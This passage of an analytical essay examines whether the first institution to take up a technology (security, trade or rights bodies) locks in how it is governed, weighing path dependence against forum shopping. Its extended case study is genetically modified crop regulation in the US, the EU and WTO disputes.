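# How the first institution to take up a technology shapes the way it is later governed

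## What a first institutional home is, and how its effect can be tested

Technology governance consists of the laws, agencies and treaties through which societies decide how people may make, sell and use a technology. When a new technology raises a public problem, an existing body usually takes it up first, such as a disarmament committee, a trade tribunal, a human rights council or a product-safety agency. Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how much it matters which body goes first. Some think it fixes, for decades, who takes part, what counts as evidence and what can be done about harms. Others think powerful states and firms pick whichever body will give them what they already want, so the body itself has little effect.

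The same software flaw might be handled differently depending on which institution takes it up. Suppose a programmer discovers an error in a phone's operating system that lets an outsider read everything on the phone, and the manufacturer does not know about it. An arms-control diplomat would see the flaw as a weapon, or part of one. The diplomat would want to know which states could use it and against whom, rely on what intelligence services are willing to disclose, and hope for a promise of restraint between governments. A trade official would see a product, since companies find such flaws and sell the means of exploiting them. The official would use contracts and product descriptions to decide who may sell to which buyers, and whether a government that blocks a sale has a lawful reason. A privacy lawyer would begin with the phone's owner, whom the diplomat and the trade official had no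 reason to consult. The lawyer would take the owner's testimony, send the phone to a laboratory and ask a court for compensation.

Each of these people works within a frame, a description of a problem that makes some facts, actors and solutions seem relevant and others not. Institutions make frames last by writing them into their mandates, the formal texts that set out what a body may discuss, decide and produce. An issue's first institutional home is the first body to receive a continuing mandate to deal with it. A body that only mentions the issue in a speech or report does not count.

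Three kinds of body recur. Security bodies were founded to deal with arms and peace, trade bodies to deal with commerce and market access, and rights bodies to protect individuals. The founding task determines the kind, whatever tools the body uses. An arrangement that controls exports of missile parts is therefore a security body, because governments founded it to limit weapons, even though it regulates commerce. Health, environment, aviation and product-safety bodies fall outside these three kinds. The United Nations General Assembly has a similar division among its committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and security, the Second economic matters, and the Third social and human rights matters. The same states sit in all three, usually through different diplomats.

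### How a body filters an issue

The argument that the first home matters starts with differences in membership, decision rules and standards of proof. A body's membership determines which governments can vote, and its rules on credentials determine whether companies, scientists or victims may speak. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a result, so agreements settle near what the most reluctant state will accept. Majority voting produces stronger texts, but outvoted states may ignore them. A trade tribunal may demand a scientific risk assessment from a government that restricts imports, while a human rights committee can act on one person's testimony.

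A remedy is what a body can do about a harm, such as a ban, an export refusal, trade retaliation, compensation or a product recall. Remedies also affect the earlier stages, because people bring a body the complaints it can act on. Exporters go to a body whose one strong tool is trade retaliation, but a farmer with a contaminated field has little reason to go there.

Much of this thinking comes from the study of American politics. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes how a "policy image", the way people understand an issue, and a "venue", an institution with authority over it, support one another. While Americans associated civilian nuclear power with progress and cheap energy, a small circle of federal officials and specialists in Congress controlled it. Critics who thought it dangerous took their case to courts, state regulators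 and other congressional committees, and each new venue strengthened the image of nuclear power as dangerous. This mutual support can therefore keep an arrangement in place for years, but it can also bring the arrangement down quickly once image and venue begin to change.

Some of the best evidence for filtering at the international level comes from rules on plant genetic resources. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) traces a century of these rules, which cover seeds, plant extracts and genes. Two of the bodies involved had broadly the same member states. Environment ministries dominated the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, and let non-governmental organisations take part. Trade and finance ministers ran the World Trade Organization (WTO) and largely kept such organisations out. In the biodiversity body, delegates debated how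 companies should share their profits with the countries that supplied the plants. In the WTO, delegates treated property rights as a way to encourage innovation, and trade ministers had barely begun to review the rules that their own governments' environment ministers were complaining about.

This comparison is about as close as world politics comes to holding the states constant while varying the institution. It is still not an experiment, since developing countries steered the question of profit-sharing to the biodiversity convention partly because it was easy to enter, and the United States, the main advocate of the WTO's patent rules, never ratified the convention.

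*The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (Alter, Meunier and colleagues, 2007) gives a clearer example of different institutions admitting different people. The European Parliament has no part in WTO negotiations, but it must approve the European Union's trade agreements with individual countries. Its members used that power to attach human rights conditions to those agreements. Officials who disliked the conditions later found legal grounds for dropping them where they obstructed a deal, so the Parliament's involvement changed the text of the agreements more reliably than it changed practice.

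### Why the filter becomes costly to change

The second step in the argument is that governments cannot adjust the filter at will. If they could, it would matter little. They cannot because of path dependence, a process in which early choices make later departures from them increasingly difficult. Many writers use the term loosely to mean that history matters, but Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, restricts it to processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely.

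Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. After *n* draws, of which *r* were red, the chance that the next ball is red is (1 + *r*)/(2 + *n*). A red ball on the first draw raises that chance from one half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, one more red moves the share only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. The proportion of red balls settles, but nobody can predict where. A hundred runs would probably give a hundred different mixtures, and chance in the first few draws affects the final mixture more than anything that happens later.

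Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce such processes, and each has a counterpart in an international body. The first is large set-up costs, such as those of a secretariat, a budget and a meeting calendar. The second is learning, as diplomats and officials master the body's procedures and precedents. The third is coordination. National laws, company manuals and other treaties copy the body's definitions, so anyone who wants to change a definition has to change all of those documents too. The fourth is self-fulfilling expectations. Governments send their best people to the forum where they expect the decision to be made, which makes it more likely to be made there.

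The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that avoidable mistakes last, arguing that far-sighted investors will back a better technology through its poor early years to collect the later profits. Pierson's answer is convincing for institutions, since nobody can patent a treaty or raise venture capital for one. Politicians also have short time horizons, and political institutions generally favour the status quo. A consensus rule is an extreme case, since one state that likes the old text can block changes to it indefinitely.

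Institutions that take up a technology later inherit the rules that earlier ones made. Raustiala and Victor use the term regime complex for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none in charge of the others. When negotiators in the late 1980s began writing patent rules for what became the WTO, plant breeders already had their own treaty, and the UN's food and agriculture body had adopted the opposite principle, that plant resources belong to everyone. The negotiators could not reconcile the two, so they required states to protect plant varieties either by patents or by some other "effective" system, and postponed the argument by scheduling a review four years later.

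The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, by contrast, faced no existing rules on the chemicals concerned, and they struck a precise bargain that reflected the parties' interests. Over the whole century, however, the rules on plants moved from common ownership to property. Raustiala and Victor found path dependence in particular rules but marked change in the system as a whole, which suggests that a first home does not prevent all later change.

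### Weak rules early, lock-in later

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) applies these ideas to technology most fully. It builds on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Rabitz explains why the same dilemma arises between states.

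Uncertainty and the unequal distribution of a technology block strong agreements in its early years. Governments are too uncertain about the science, the engineering and the commercial prospects to work out what they would gain or lose from a rule. States that own the technology also care most about its benefits, while states that lack it care most about its risks. For instance, governments with a strong agricultural biotechnology industry prefer rules that ease exports, while those without one prefer precaution. Under these conditions states can agree only on declarations, guidelines and recommendations. Both obstacles shrink as knowledge accumulates and the technology spreads.

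By then, factories, agencies, university departments, professional habits and laws have formed around the technology, in what Rabitz and others call a sociotechnical system, and changing any part of it disturbs the rest. The early non-binding rules are part of that system, so when states can finally agree on something binding, they add to what exists. A recommendation becomes a treaty obligation with much the same content, and the better arrangements that states might have designed at the start, or later from scratch, never come about.

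Synthetic biology, the deliberate design or re-engineering of living things, illustrates the early phase. Research is concentrated in a handful of industrialised countries and China, and specialists still disagree about where the field begins. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes. Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed misuse at their review conferences but have prescribed nothing specific. Decisions under the biodiversity convention mostly restate existing commitments. Low-capacity countries have asked for technology transfer or protection from risk, while the United States has avoided rules that would burden its companies.

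Nuclear power illustrates the later phase. It appeared in the 1950s, and by 2024 reactors were operating in 32 countries. Safety rules grew denser and more binding. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states adopted treaties on notification and emergency assistance. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made previously voluntary technical provisions legally binding. Yet the content of the rules changed little, even though accidents of Chernobyl's size have led to major reform in other fields. The notification and assistance treaties cover the aftermath of accidents but not prevention, the 1994 convention has weak provisions on reporting and review, and the disputes over openness that followed Chernobyl continued after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

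The nuclear case mostly fits the theory, but early rules are not always soft. States concluded binding treaties on liability for nuclear damage in 1960 and 1963, when the industry was young and few countries had reactors. Rabitz calls the pattern a tendency and allows for exceptions, for example where states trade concessions on unrelated issues. A more serious difficulty is that Menno Kamminga, whom Rabitz cites in support, traces the weakness of the safety rules to the preferences of the nuclear industry. If the industry and its host governments wanted weak oversight in both 1960 and 1994, their steady interests would produce the same record without any lock-in.

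The theory is also more about the content of rules than about which body holds them. Synthetic biology has weak rules in a health body, a weapons treaty and an environmental treaty at once, as Rabitz would predict. Nothing in this pattern suggests that the choice among the three has mattered so far.

### The rival explanation

The early draws from Pierson's urn are partly accidental. If a strong state deliberately picks the red ball instead, the urn will still fill with red, and a later observer will attribute this to the early draw rather than to the state's preference. This is called the selection effect, in which actors choose the institutional home that suits them, so their interests cause the outcome rather than the home.

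Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, gives this position its strongest form. Drezner accepts that a single, well-defined institution can restrain even a great power, because everyone can see when it breaks the rules. The restraint weakens as institutions multiply, because states can choose among several sets of rules, and a government that breaks one can claim to be obeying another. No court has authority over all the treaties to decide which prevails. Working with overlapping rules takes lawyers and specialists, and large states have plenty of both. Weak states can also engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the existing body most likely to give them the result they want, but strong states do it better and can found a new body when no existing one suits them. In 1999 the United States bombed Serbia with the backing of NATO instead of the UN Security Council.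 After the financial crises of the 1990s, the G7 governments moved rule-making from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to a new and smaller forum.

Drezner uses "viscosity", a term from physics, for the resistance a state meets when it tries to change forums. He considers membership, legal form and legitimacy as possible sources of viscosity, and finds that none of them stops a determined great power for long. If he is right, a first institutional home lasts only as long as powerful states have no reason to leave it.

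Kranke (2017) points out in *From Forum Shopping to Forum Shaping* that states can shop only among the forums on offer, and that the staff of international organisations help decide what is on offer. In 1988 Argentina obtained a World Bank loan while the IMF was withholding its own money. The two organisations signed an agreement the following year, and the Bank has since made no such loans without an IMF assessment of the borrower's economy. This only partly answers Drezner, because his claim is about strong states and Argentina was a borrower.

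Another of Kranke's examples comes closer to testing it. In 2010 the IMF began to expect regular checks of the financial sectors of the 25 countries that mattered most to world finance. Staff proposed a check every three years, but the governments' representatives on the board thought that too demanding, and they settled on every five years. Officials had some influence over even powerful states, within limits that the states set. In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Drezner later softened the claim, describing the effects on powerful actors' strategies as still open to debate.

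### A home that states could leave

Intellectual property has changed homes several times, and its history partly supports both sides. For decades its main international home was the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, and its predecessors. In the trade negotiations that created the WTO, the United States and European governments moved the subject to the new organization, where they could tie patent protection to access to rich markets, which developing countries wanted. Susan Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* credits a committee of twelve American chief executives, from the pharmaceutical, entertainment and software industries, with building support for the resulting agreement, known as TRIPS. The 1994 agreement sets minimum standards that WTO members must enforce.

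After losing in the WTO, developing countries turned to what the legal scholar Laurence Helfer calls regime shifting, moving an issue from one body to another to change the rules that apply to it. Forum shopping, by contrast, seeks a good result in a single dispute. With allied campaign groups, these governments raised intellectual property in bodies for health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. In the contribution that Alter and colleagues summarise, Helfer describes how they obtained statements there on balancing patents against goals such as public health, then used those statements to bargain for exceptions at the WTO.

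In November 2001, WTO members meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. The United States and the European Union had wanted something narrower. Drezner attributes their retreat largely to timing. Two months after the attacks of 11 September, and two years after trade talks in Seattle had collapsed, they badly needed a successful meeting, and developing countries would not agree to one without concessions on medicines. Once that pressure lifted, both pursued bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent terms, and by Drezner's account recovered much of what they had lost.

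The episode supports the view that strong states can leave a home, and it shows that weaker states can too if they have allies and other bodies willing to listen. It also shows that a home can keep some influence after states leave it. The developing countries had to return to the WTO because the binding text was there. The stricter bilateral terms became known as "TRIPS-plus", a name that refers back to the agreement their sponsors were trying to exceed. Drezner concedes that the effort already put into the WTO made it harder for the great powers to move the subject again, and that Doha left them with a second-best result.

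### Three tests

If the way a technology is governed stays the same over time, that alone cannot show whether the cause is the first institution or the interests of those who chose it, since either could keep governance stable. Genetically modified crops, dangerous pathogens, cyber conflict, cybercrime and spyware, drones, autonomous weapons and AI have passed through institutions different enough to allow sharper comparisons.

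One test is whether the pattern of participants, evidence and remedies survives a change in power or stakes. In Cato Unbound's *thickening global government* (2007), Drezner predicts that a rise in the number of great powers will bring more new forums and more forum shopping. If the first home keeps its role after a new power has arrived, or after a disaster has raised the stakes, that is evidence against the rival view. The evidence is much weaker if the states that matter still want what they wanted before, which is the problem with the nuclear example.

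A test of vocabulary asks whether a new body that takes up the issue keeps the old definitions. Definitions are easy to copy and awkward to replace, so a first home's influence is likely to persist in them after it has lost control of the issue. But shared wording can have other causes. When the UN's food and agriculture body began to accept that states own their plant resources, it used the exact words still being negotiated for the biodiversity convention. Raustiala and Victor attribute this to a consensus that was already forming. Stronger evidence would be a definition that the new body keeps even though it fits the body's task badly, or one that members tried to change and could not.

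The remaining test is whether the institution's sponsor got what it wanted. If it did, the selection effect is enough to explain the outcome. If the sponsor ended up with participants it meant to keep out, a standard of proof it cannot meet or a remedy used against it, the institution itself affected the outcome. This test requires evidence from the time, such as negotiating proposals, votes and internal papers, because governments tend to describe whatever they obtained as their original aim.

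## Genetically modified crops in the United States and the European Union

A genetically modified crop carries DNA that scientists have altered in a laboratory rather than by crossing plants. American farmers grow such crops on most of their maize and soybean land, while European farmers grow very few, although both economies are rich and have large seed companies and capable regulators. The first bodies to take charge do not easily explain the difference, because both were committees of molecular biologists, and neither kept control of the subject once crops were ready to leave the laboratory.

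### A committee inside the research funder

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. The eleven signatories worried that *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, might pass new genes to other microbes there. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. The researchers had in effect nominated their own overseer, an agency that funded much of their work.

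The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes three working groups that prepared for the meeting, on plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that the participants wanted containment, with barriers as strict as the estimated risk required. The measures ranged from lab coats and a ban on mouth pipetting to airlocks and filtered air, together with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants recognised that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but left those for the longer term. Containment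 makes sense for bacteria in a laboratory but is of little use for crops, which have to be planted outdoors.

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 turned these ideas into four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) noted that the guidelines lacked the force of regulations and covered only research that NIH funded. The penalty for violations was loss of that funding. Federal, state and local legislators proposed stricter controls during the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, none became law. That history calls the system a success, which seems fair for laboratory work, since experience within a few years suggested that the dangers were small.

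Private companies also followed the guidelines voluntarily, and some states and cities required every genetic engineering business to comply. This is the coordination effect Pierson describes, in which other rules copy an early one and make it harder to replace.

### The frost experiment

In 1978 NIH gave its director power to make exceptions to the ban on release. The director promised to ask the committee for clearer standards, but by 1985 none had appeared. NIH approved field tests of maize from Stanford in 1981 and of tomatoes and tobacco from Cornell in 1983, though practical problems stopped both. In September 1982 two Berkeley scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked to spray potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria they had altered to no longer trigger frost. They hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural kind.

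The committee first voted seven to five for the experiment, with two abstentions, but the director withheld approval. After the applicants cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour. In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and other plaintiffs sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the experiment and all similar NIH approvals.

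The D.C. Circuit's ruling on appeal, *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), shows how the committee handled evidence. NIH's own impact statement on the 1976 guidelines had warned that escaped organisms might multiply and spread. Yet the minutes of the 1983 meeting contained one sentence on this risk, stating that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. A reviewer had copied it almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. The court kept the Berkeley experiment on hold until NIH did a proper assessment, but lifted the general ban on approvals.

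Sirica had described the NIH committee as made up mainly of eminent scientists in the field, and a congressional report had found its expertise and jurisdiction too narrow for judging releases of engineered organisms. Judge George MacKinnon, who agreed with the result on appeal, defended the scientists. He thought they saw little risk in releasing organisms much like those already living at the site, and that the plaintiffs had ignored a public invitation to comment. He was right that NIH had not excluded anyone, but the lawsuit required the committee to consider an ecological question, which the comment period had not.

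In March 1986, a federal court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit for a test of engineered bacteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The proposal was almost identical to Berkeley's, and the challenger was the same. But EPA worked under a pesticide law with its own environmental review, and courts generally treated such reviews as equivalent to the study that NIH had failed to produce. EPA had also had two years to learn from NIH's defeat, so the cases are not perfectly comparable. Even so, the parties' interests had barely changed and probably do not explain the different outcomes.

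### Old statutes for new products

By then the White House was already moving oversight of products away from the research funder. A working group formed in spring 1984 examined the existing laws and found most of them adequate. Its conclusions became the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which still organises American regulation. The group wanted to protect health and the environment while avoiding "impeding the growth of an infant industry". It preferred existing laws because they offered immediate protection and certainty for companies, and because engineered products were too varied for one law to cover easily.

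The framework therefore divided products by use. It assigned food and drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pesticides and many microorganisms to EPA, and plants, animals and their diseases and pests to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Much the same food-safety officials would be responsible for engineered and ordinary tomatoes. Hoffmann (1989) notes that the government first considered a supervisory board above the agencies but settled for a committee that could only advise and coordinate, and that the agencies issued almost no relevant new rules between 1984 and 1986.

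The selection effect fits this episode well. A White House statement of June 1986 described biotechnology as a coming "major industrial force" and the United States as the world leader in it (Reagan Library, 1986). An administration with that outlook had good reason to prefer familiar regulators and no new law. The NIH period still had some influence, since USDA's research branch adopted the NIH Guidelines with modifications.

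### Europe's definition

The European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of researchers, ran a standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* shows that its members' concerns closely matched those of American scientists. Paul Berg had discussed the hazards of his planned experiments with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, two years before the American conference usually credited with raising the alarm.

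The break came when the environment department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted Directive 90/220, which the member governments adopted in 1990. The directive covered the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), defined as organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Because the process of modification triggered regulation, a company needed consent before releasing a modified plant even if it looked and behaved like an ordinary one.

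An annex exempted certain older techniques, including mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Breeders had done this for decades, and nobody wanted to relicense the resulting varieties.

The directive was meant to protect the single market as well as the environment. Its treaty basis was the article on the single market, and Denmark had already passed a strict gene technology law in 1986. Without common rules, each country might have closed its market to products that its neighbours allowed. The Commission's environment department gave the rules their form, but governments already uneasy about the technology had helped to bring the subject to it.

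### One maize, two procedures

MON 810 is a maize that the American company Monsanto engineered in the 1990s to produce a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The protein kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks. Regulators in the United States and the European Union asked quite different questions about the plant.

| | United States | European Union, under Directive 90/220 |
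|---|---|---|
| Who received the application | USDA for field release, EPA for the insecticide, FDA for food through a voluntary consultation | One national authority, here the French one, which shared the file with the Commission and the other governments |
| Main evidence | Whether the plant could act as a plant pest, whether the protein harmed people or other insects, how the grain compared with ordinary maize | What the modification was and what risks its release posed to health and the environment |
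| Who could object | Members of the public, by comment or lawsuit, on grounds that each agency's statutes or general administrative law allowed | Any member government, which could force a collective decision |
| What officials could refuse | Each agency could withhold its own clearance | The Commission and governments could refuse the product for the whole EU, and one country could later suspend it at home |

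USDA's authority came, oddly, from laws against plant pests. Under the framework, an engineered plant was a "regulated article" if it contained genetic material from a plant pest. MON 810 qualified because its engineers had used a short stretch of DNA from a virus that infects cauliflowers. EPA's *Regulatory Framework* describes a broader power over all pesticides, including those from biotechnology, and over their residues in food.

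By the end of 1996 the three American agencies had finished reviewing the maize. In Europe the French authorities supported it, other governments objected, and the Commission authorised it in April 1998. Austria suspended it in 1999, France in 2008 and Germany in 2009, each citing risks to health or the environment. Spanish farmers, under the same directive, continued to plant it. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of an authorised crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them did so.

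European law gave hesitant governments several opportunities to refuse genetically modified crops, but the hesitation itself came from national politics. That is why Spain and Austria differed. The directive allowed Austria to oppose the crops by legal means, and a Spanish minister who disagreed could not override that opposition.

### What outlasted the environment department

In March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably passed to people through beef. Officials had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and the announcement discredited the advice that governments and the European Commission had relied on. The Commission moved its food-safety committees to the department for consumer health. In 2002 the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientists assess risks while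 the Commission and governments decide how to respond. A 2003 regulation brought modified food and feed into this system. In 2010 the Commission's health department also took over the rules on releasing modified organisms, which the environment department had run for two decades.

The crisis is a fair case for the first test, whether a pattern survives a change in stakes. It made the EU system stricter but left its main features in place. The responsible department and the expert body changed and public attention grew enormously, but the definition of a modified organism, the requirement for prior consent and the governments' role in decisions stayed the same. Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 directive, kept the process trigger and added time limits on consents, monitoring after release and more information for the public.

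Gene editing, a set of techniques that change DNA at a chosen place, tested the EU's legal vocabulary because it can produce mutations that might also have arisen naturally. The Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and its allies asked whether such plants were subject to GMO law or covered by its old exemption for mutagenesis. In July 2018, in case C-528/16, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly been developed since the EU's GMO directive was adopted in 2001. The directive's wording did not require this ruling. The Court's legal adviser had read the exemption more broadly, but the judges chose the cautious reading because of the directive's protective purpose.

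Much effort then went into getting around the definition. The member governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO legislation was not fit for regulating plants from certain new techniques. Laboratories complained that no test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with identical DNA. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and in June 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the European Commission, it enters into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain under the older law until then, ten years after the ruling that many governments wanted to revisit.

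The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts genes from plants that breeders could have crossed anyway. It puts them in category 1 if they could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, which officials judge by limits on the size and number of genetic changes. Once officials have verified this for a plant, GMO law no longer applies to it. All other plants made with these techniques are category 2. They still need authorisation, labelling and tracing, and governments may still forbid farmers to grow them. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticidal substance are category 2 however small the edit.

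The grounds for objection have also narrowed. When a company seeks category 1 status before a field trial, a national authority checks the claim. The Commission or other governments can object only if they believe the plant does not meet the conditions, not because they oppose the technology itself.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the change as a move from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up, which is truer of the criteria than of the procedure. A breeder must obtain a declaration before releasing an edited plant, but not before releasing one with the identical mutation found in a field. The edited variety also goes into a public database, its seed carries a label, and organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 plants remain under GMO law wherever the new text has no special rule. Legislators still started from the 1990 concept, though it now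 has many exceptions.

### Changing the American rules

The American arrangement has been just as hard to change, though for less visible reasons. When the White House ordered an update of the Coordinated Framework in 2015, it told the same three agencies to clarify their roles but did not ask whether there should be three.

Meanwhile the plant-pest test had begun to give strange results. In 2016 USDA told a Pennsylvania scientist that it would not regulate a mushroom he had edited to resist browning, since it contained no DNA from a plant pest. A similar mushroom with some viral DNA might have needed a permit. The process had always mattered to USDA, although Americans often describe their system as one that looks at products and ignores process. It mattered because of the old statute more than because of any theory of risk.

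USDA's SECURE rule of 2020 tried to fix this. It exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and focused reviews on a plant's new trait and how it worked. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the rule, ruling that USDA had not adequately explained why it was departing from its earlier findings on the exemptions and on using its power over noxious weeds. The department went back to the older regulations. As in 1984, opponents of an engineered organism won because a court found an agency's reasoning inadequate, and they did not have to prove that the organism was dangerous.

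This is a kind of lock-in, but the 1986 framework caused only part of it. American administrative law requires agencies to justify any sharp change in policy, whichever body first handled the issue. Congress also had not written a biotechnology statute that could have given USDA a clearer task.

### Food scares, public opinion and farm interests

The BSE crisis, the most popular explanation for Europe's caution, can account for the severity of European policy after 1996 but not for the decision to make the process of genetic modification the trigger for regulation. The EU approved imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans in April 1996, two weeks after the British announcement about beef. Shoppers who had just learned to distrust official assurances were then given official assurances about a new food. But the directive dates from 1990, before anyone had established that BSE infected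 people.

David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) finds that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that European rules were often stricter afterwards, in fields as different as chemicals, beef hormones and modified food. Vogel attributes the change to public pressure, the preferences of influential officials and changing standards for judging risk. Since these fields had different institutional histories but changed in the same direction, the body that first handled GMOs is unlikely to have been the main reason Europe regulated them strictly.

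Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) traces the differences further back, to the political cultures in which regulators work. American officials came to see biotechnology as a supply of products, British officials as a process that needed oversight in advance, and German officials as a state-backed programme that had to prove its legitimacy. On this account, institutions reflect national habits of deciding whom to trust and how to test a claim. This explains well why European governments applied one directive so differently. The account fits the two Berkeley-style bacteria tests less well, because American judges, plaintiffs and scientists were involved in both and the agency's legal footing changed the result.

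Commercial interests also differed. American grain farmers adopted the crops quickly and wanted export markets for them. European supermarkets stood to lose more from worried customers than to gain from cheaper soy, and from 1998 several British chains removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. European farmers were divided, and the union behind the 2018 case feared dependence on seed companies. In *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer explain the difference between the two systems by these interests, together with institutions, ideas and food scares that happened by chance. They argue that each system then became entrenched, so that even an American complaint to the World Trade Organization brought little convergence.

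The 2026 reform fits an account based on interests better than one based on lock-in. The regulation's preamble gives competitiveness, climate resistance and strategic autonomy as reasons for easier rules. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision". The law changed with the support of farm lobbies, the Commission and a majority of governments. But its supporters had to frame their plan as an exemption from GMO law, accept a label on the seed, and leave the rules for older engineered crops such as MON 810 unchanged.

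## Genetically modified crops in trade disputes

A government that refuses a modified crop usually also refuses another country's exports, so disputes over these crops soon reached international bodies. Two sets of rules apply. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS agreement) came into force with the WTO in 1995 and covers measures against pests, diseases and unsafe food. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers trade in living modified organisms such as seeds and unmilled grain.

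It is not clear whether the biodiversity convention or the SPS agreement was the first institutional home for modified crops. The 1992 convention gave an environmental body the earlier mandate by committing its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms. But the SPS agreement had binding rules and a working tribunal five years before the Protocol existed, although its negotiators were thinking mainly of a dispute over hormone-treated beef.

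Exporting countries preferred the WTO. At biosafety talks in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay rejected a draft that most other delegations could accept, and the talks collapsed. Later that year Canada and the United States pressed for a WTO working party on biotechnology. The European Commission's negotiators agreed to one at the Seattle trade meeting, but several European environment ministers disowned the deal, and the meeting then failed. When the biosafety talks resumed in Montreal, the six exporters obtained a lighter procedure for bulk grain. An exporter of seed must notify the importing government and wait for its consent before the first shipment, but for grain meant for food, feed or processing, governments post their decisions in a shared database.

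| | SPS agreement | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific uncertainty | A government may restrict imports provisionally when evidence is insufficient, but must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time | Uncertainty about the extent of possible harm need not stop a government from refusing an import, and no deadline for review applies unless an exporter brings new information |
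| Burden of proof | The complaining government must first make a plausible case of breach; the importer must then answer it, normally with a risk assessment | The importer needs a risk assessment, but may require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it |
| Who may bring or join a case | Member governments only; other members may join as third parties, and outsiders may send briefs that the panel is free to ignore | Parties to the Protocol, which may ask a compliance committee to look at their own difficulties or at another party whose conduct affects them |
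| Consequence of a breach | The government must change the measure, or face compensation claims or trade retaliation in proportion to the lost trade | Advice, assistance, an action plan, a caution or publication of the breach |

The two texts are closer on science than their reputations suggest, since both call for a risk assessment. They differ more in enforcement. A WTO panel report takes effect unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, objects. The parties to the biodiversity convention have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so they decide these by consensus.

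Negotiators also left the relationship between the treaties unsettled. The Protocol's preamble contains a sentence preserving rights under existing agreements, which exporters could rely on, and another denying that the Protocol is subordinate to those agreements, which importers could rely on.

### The complaint against Europe

On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada opened a WTO case about European restrictions on modified crops, according to the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Argentina joined them. All three had belonged to the exporters' group at Cartagena, and none had ratified the Protocol, which came into force thirteen days after the WTO established the panel. Seventeen other WTO members, including Mexico, were third parties in the American case.

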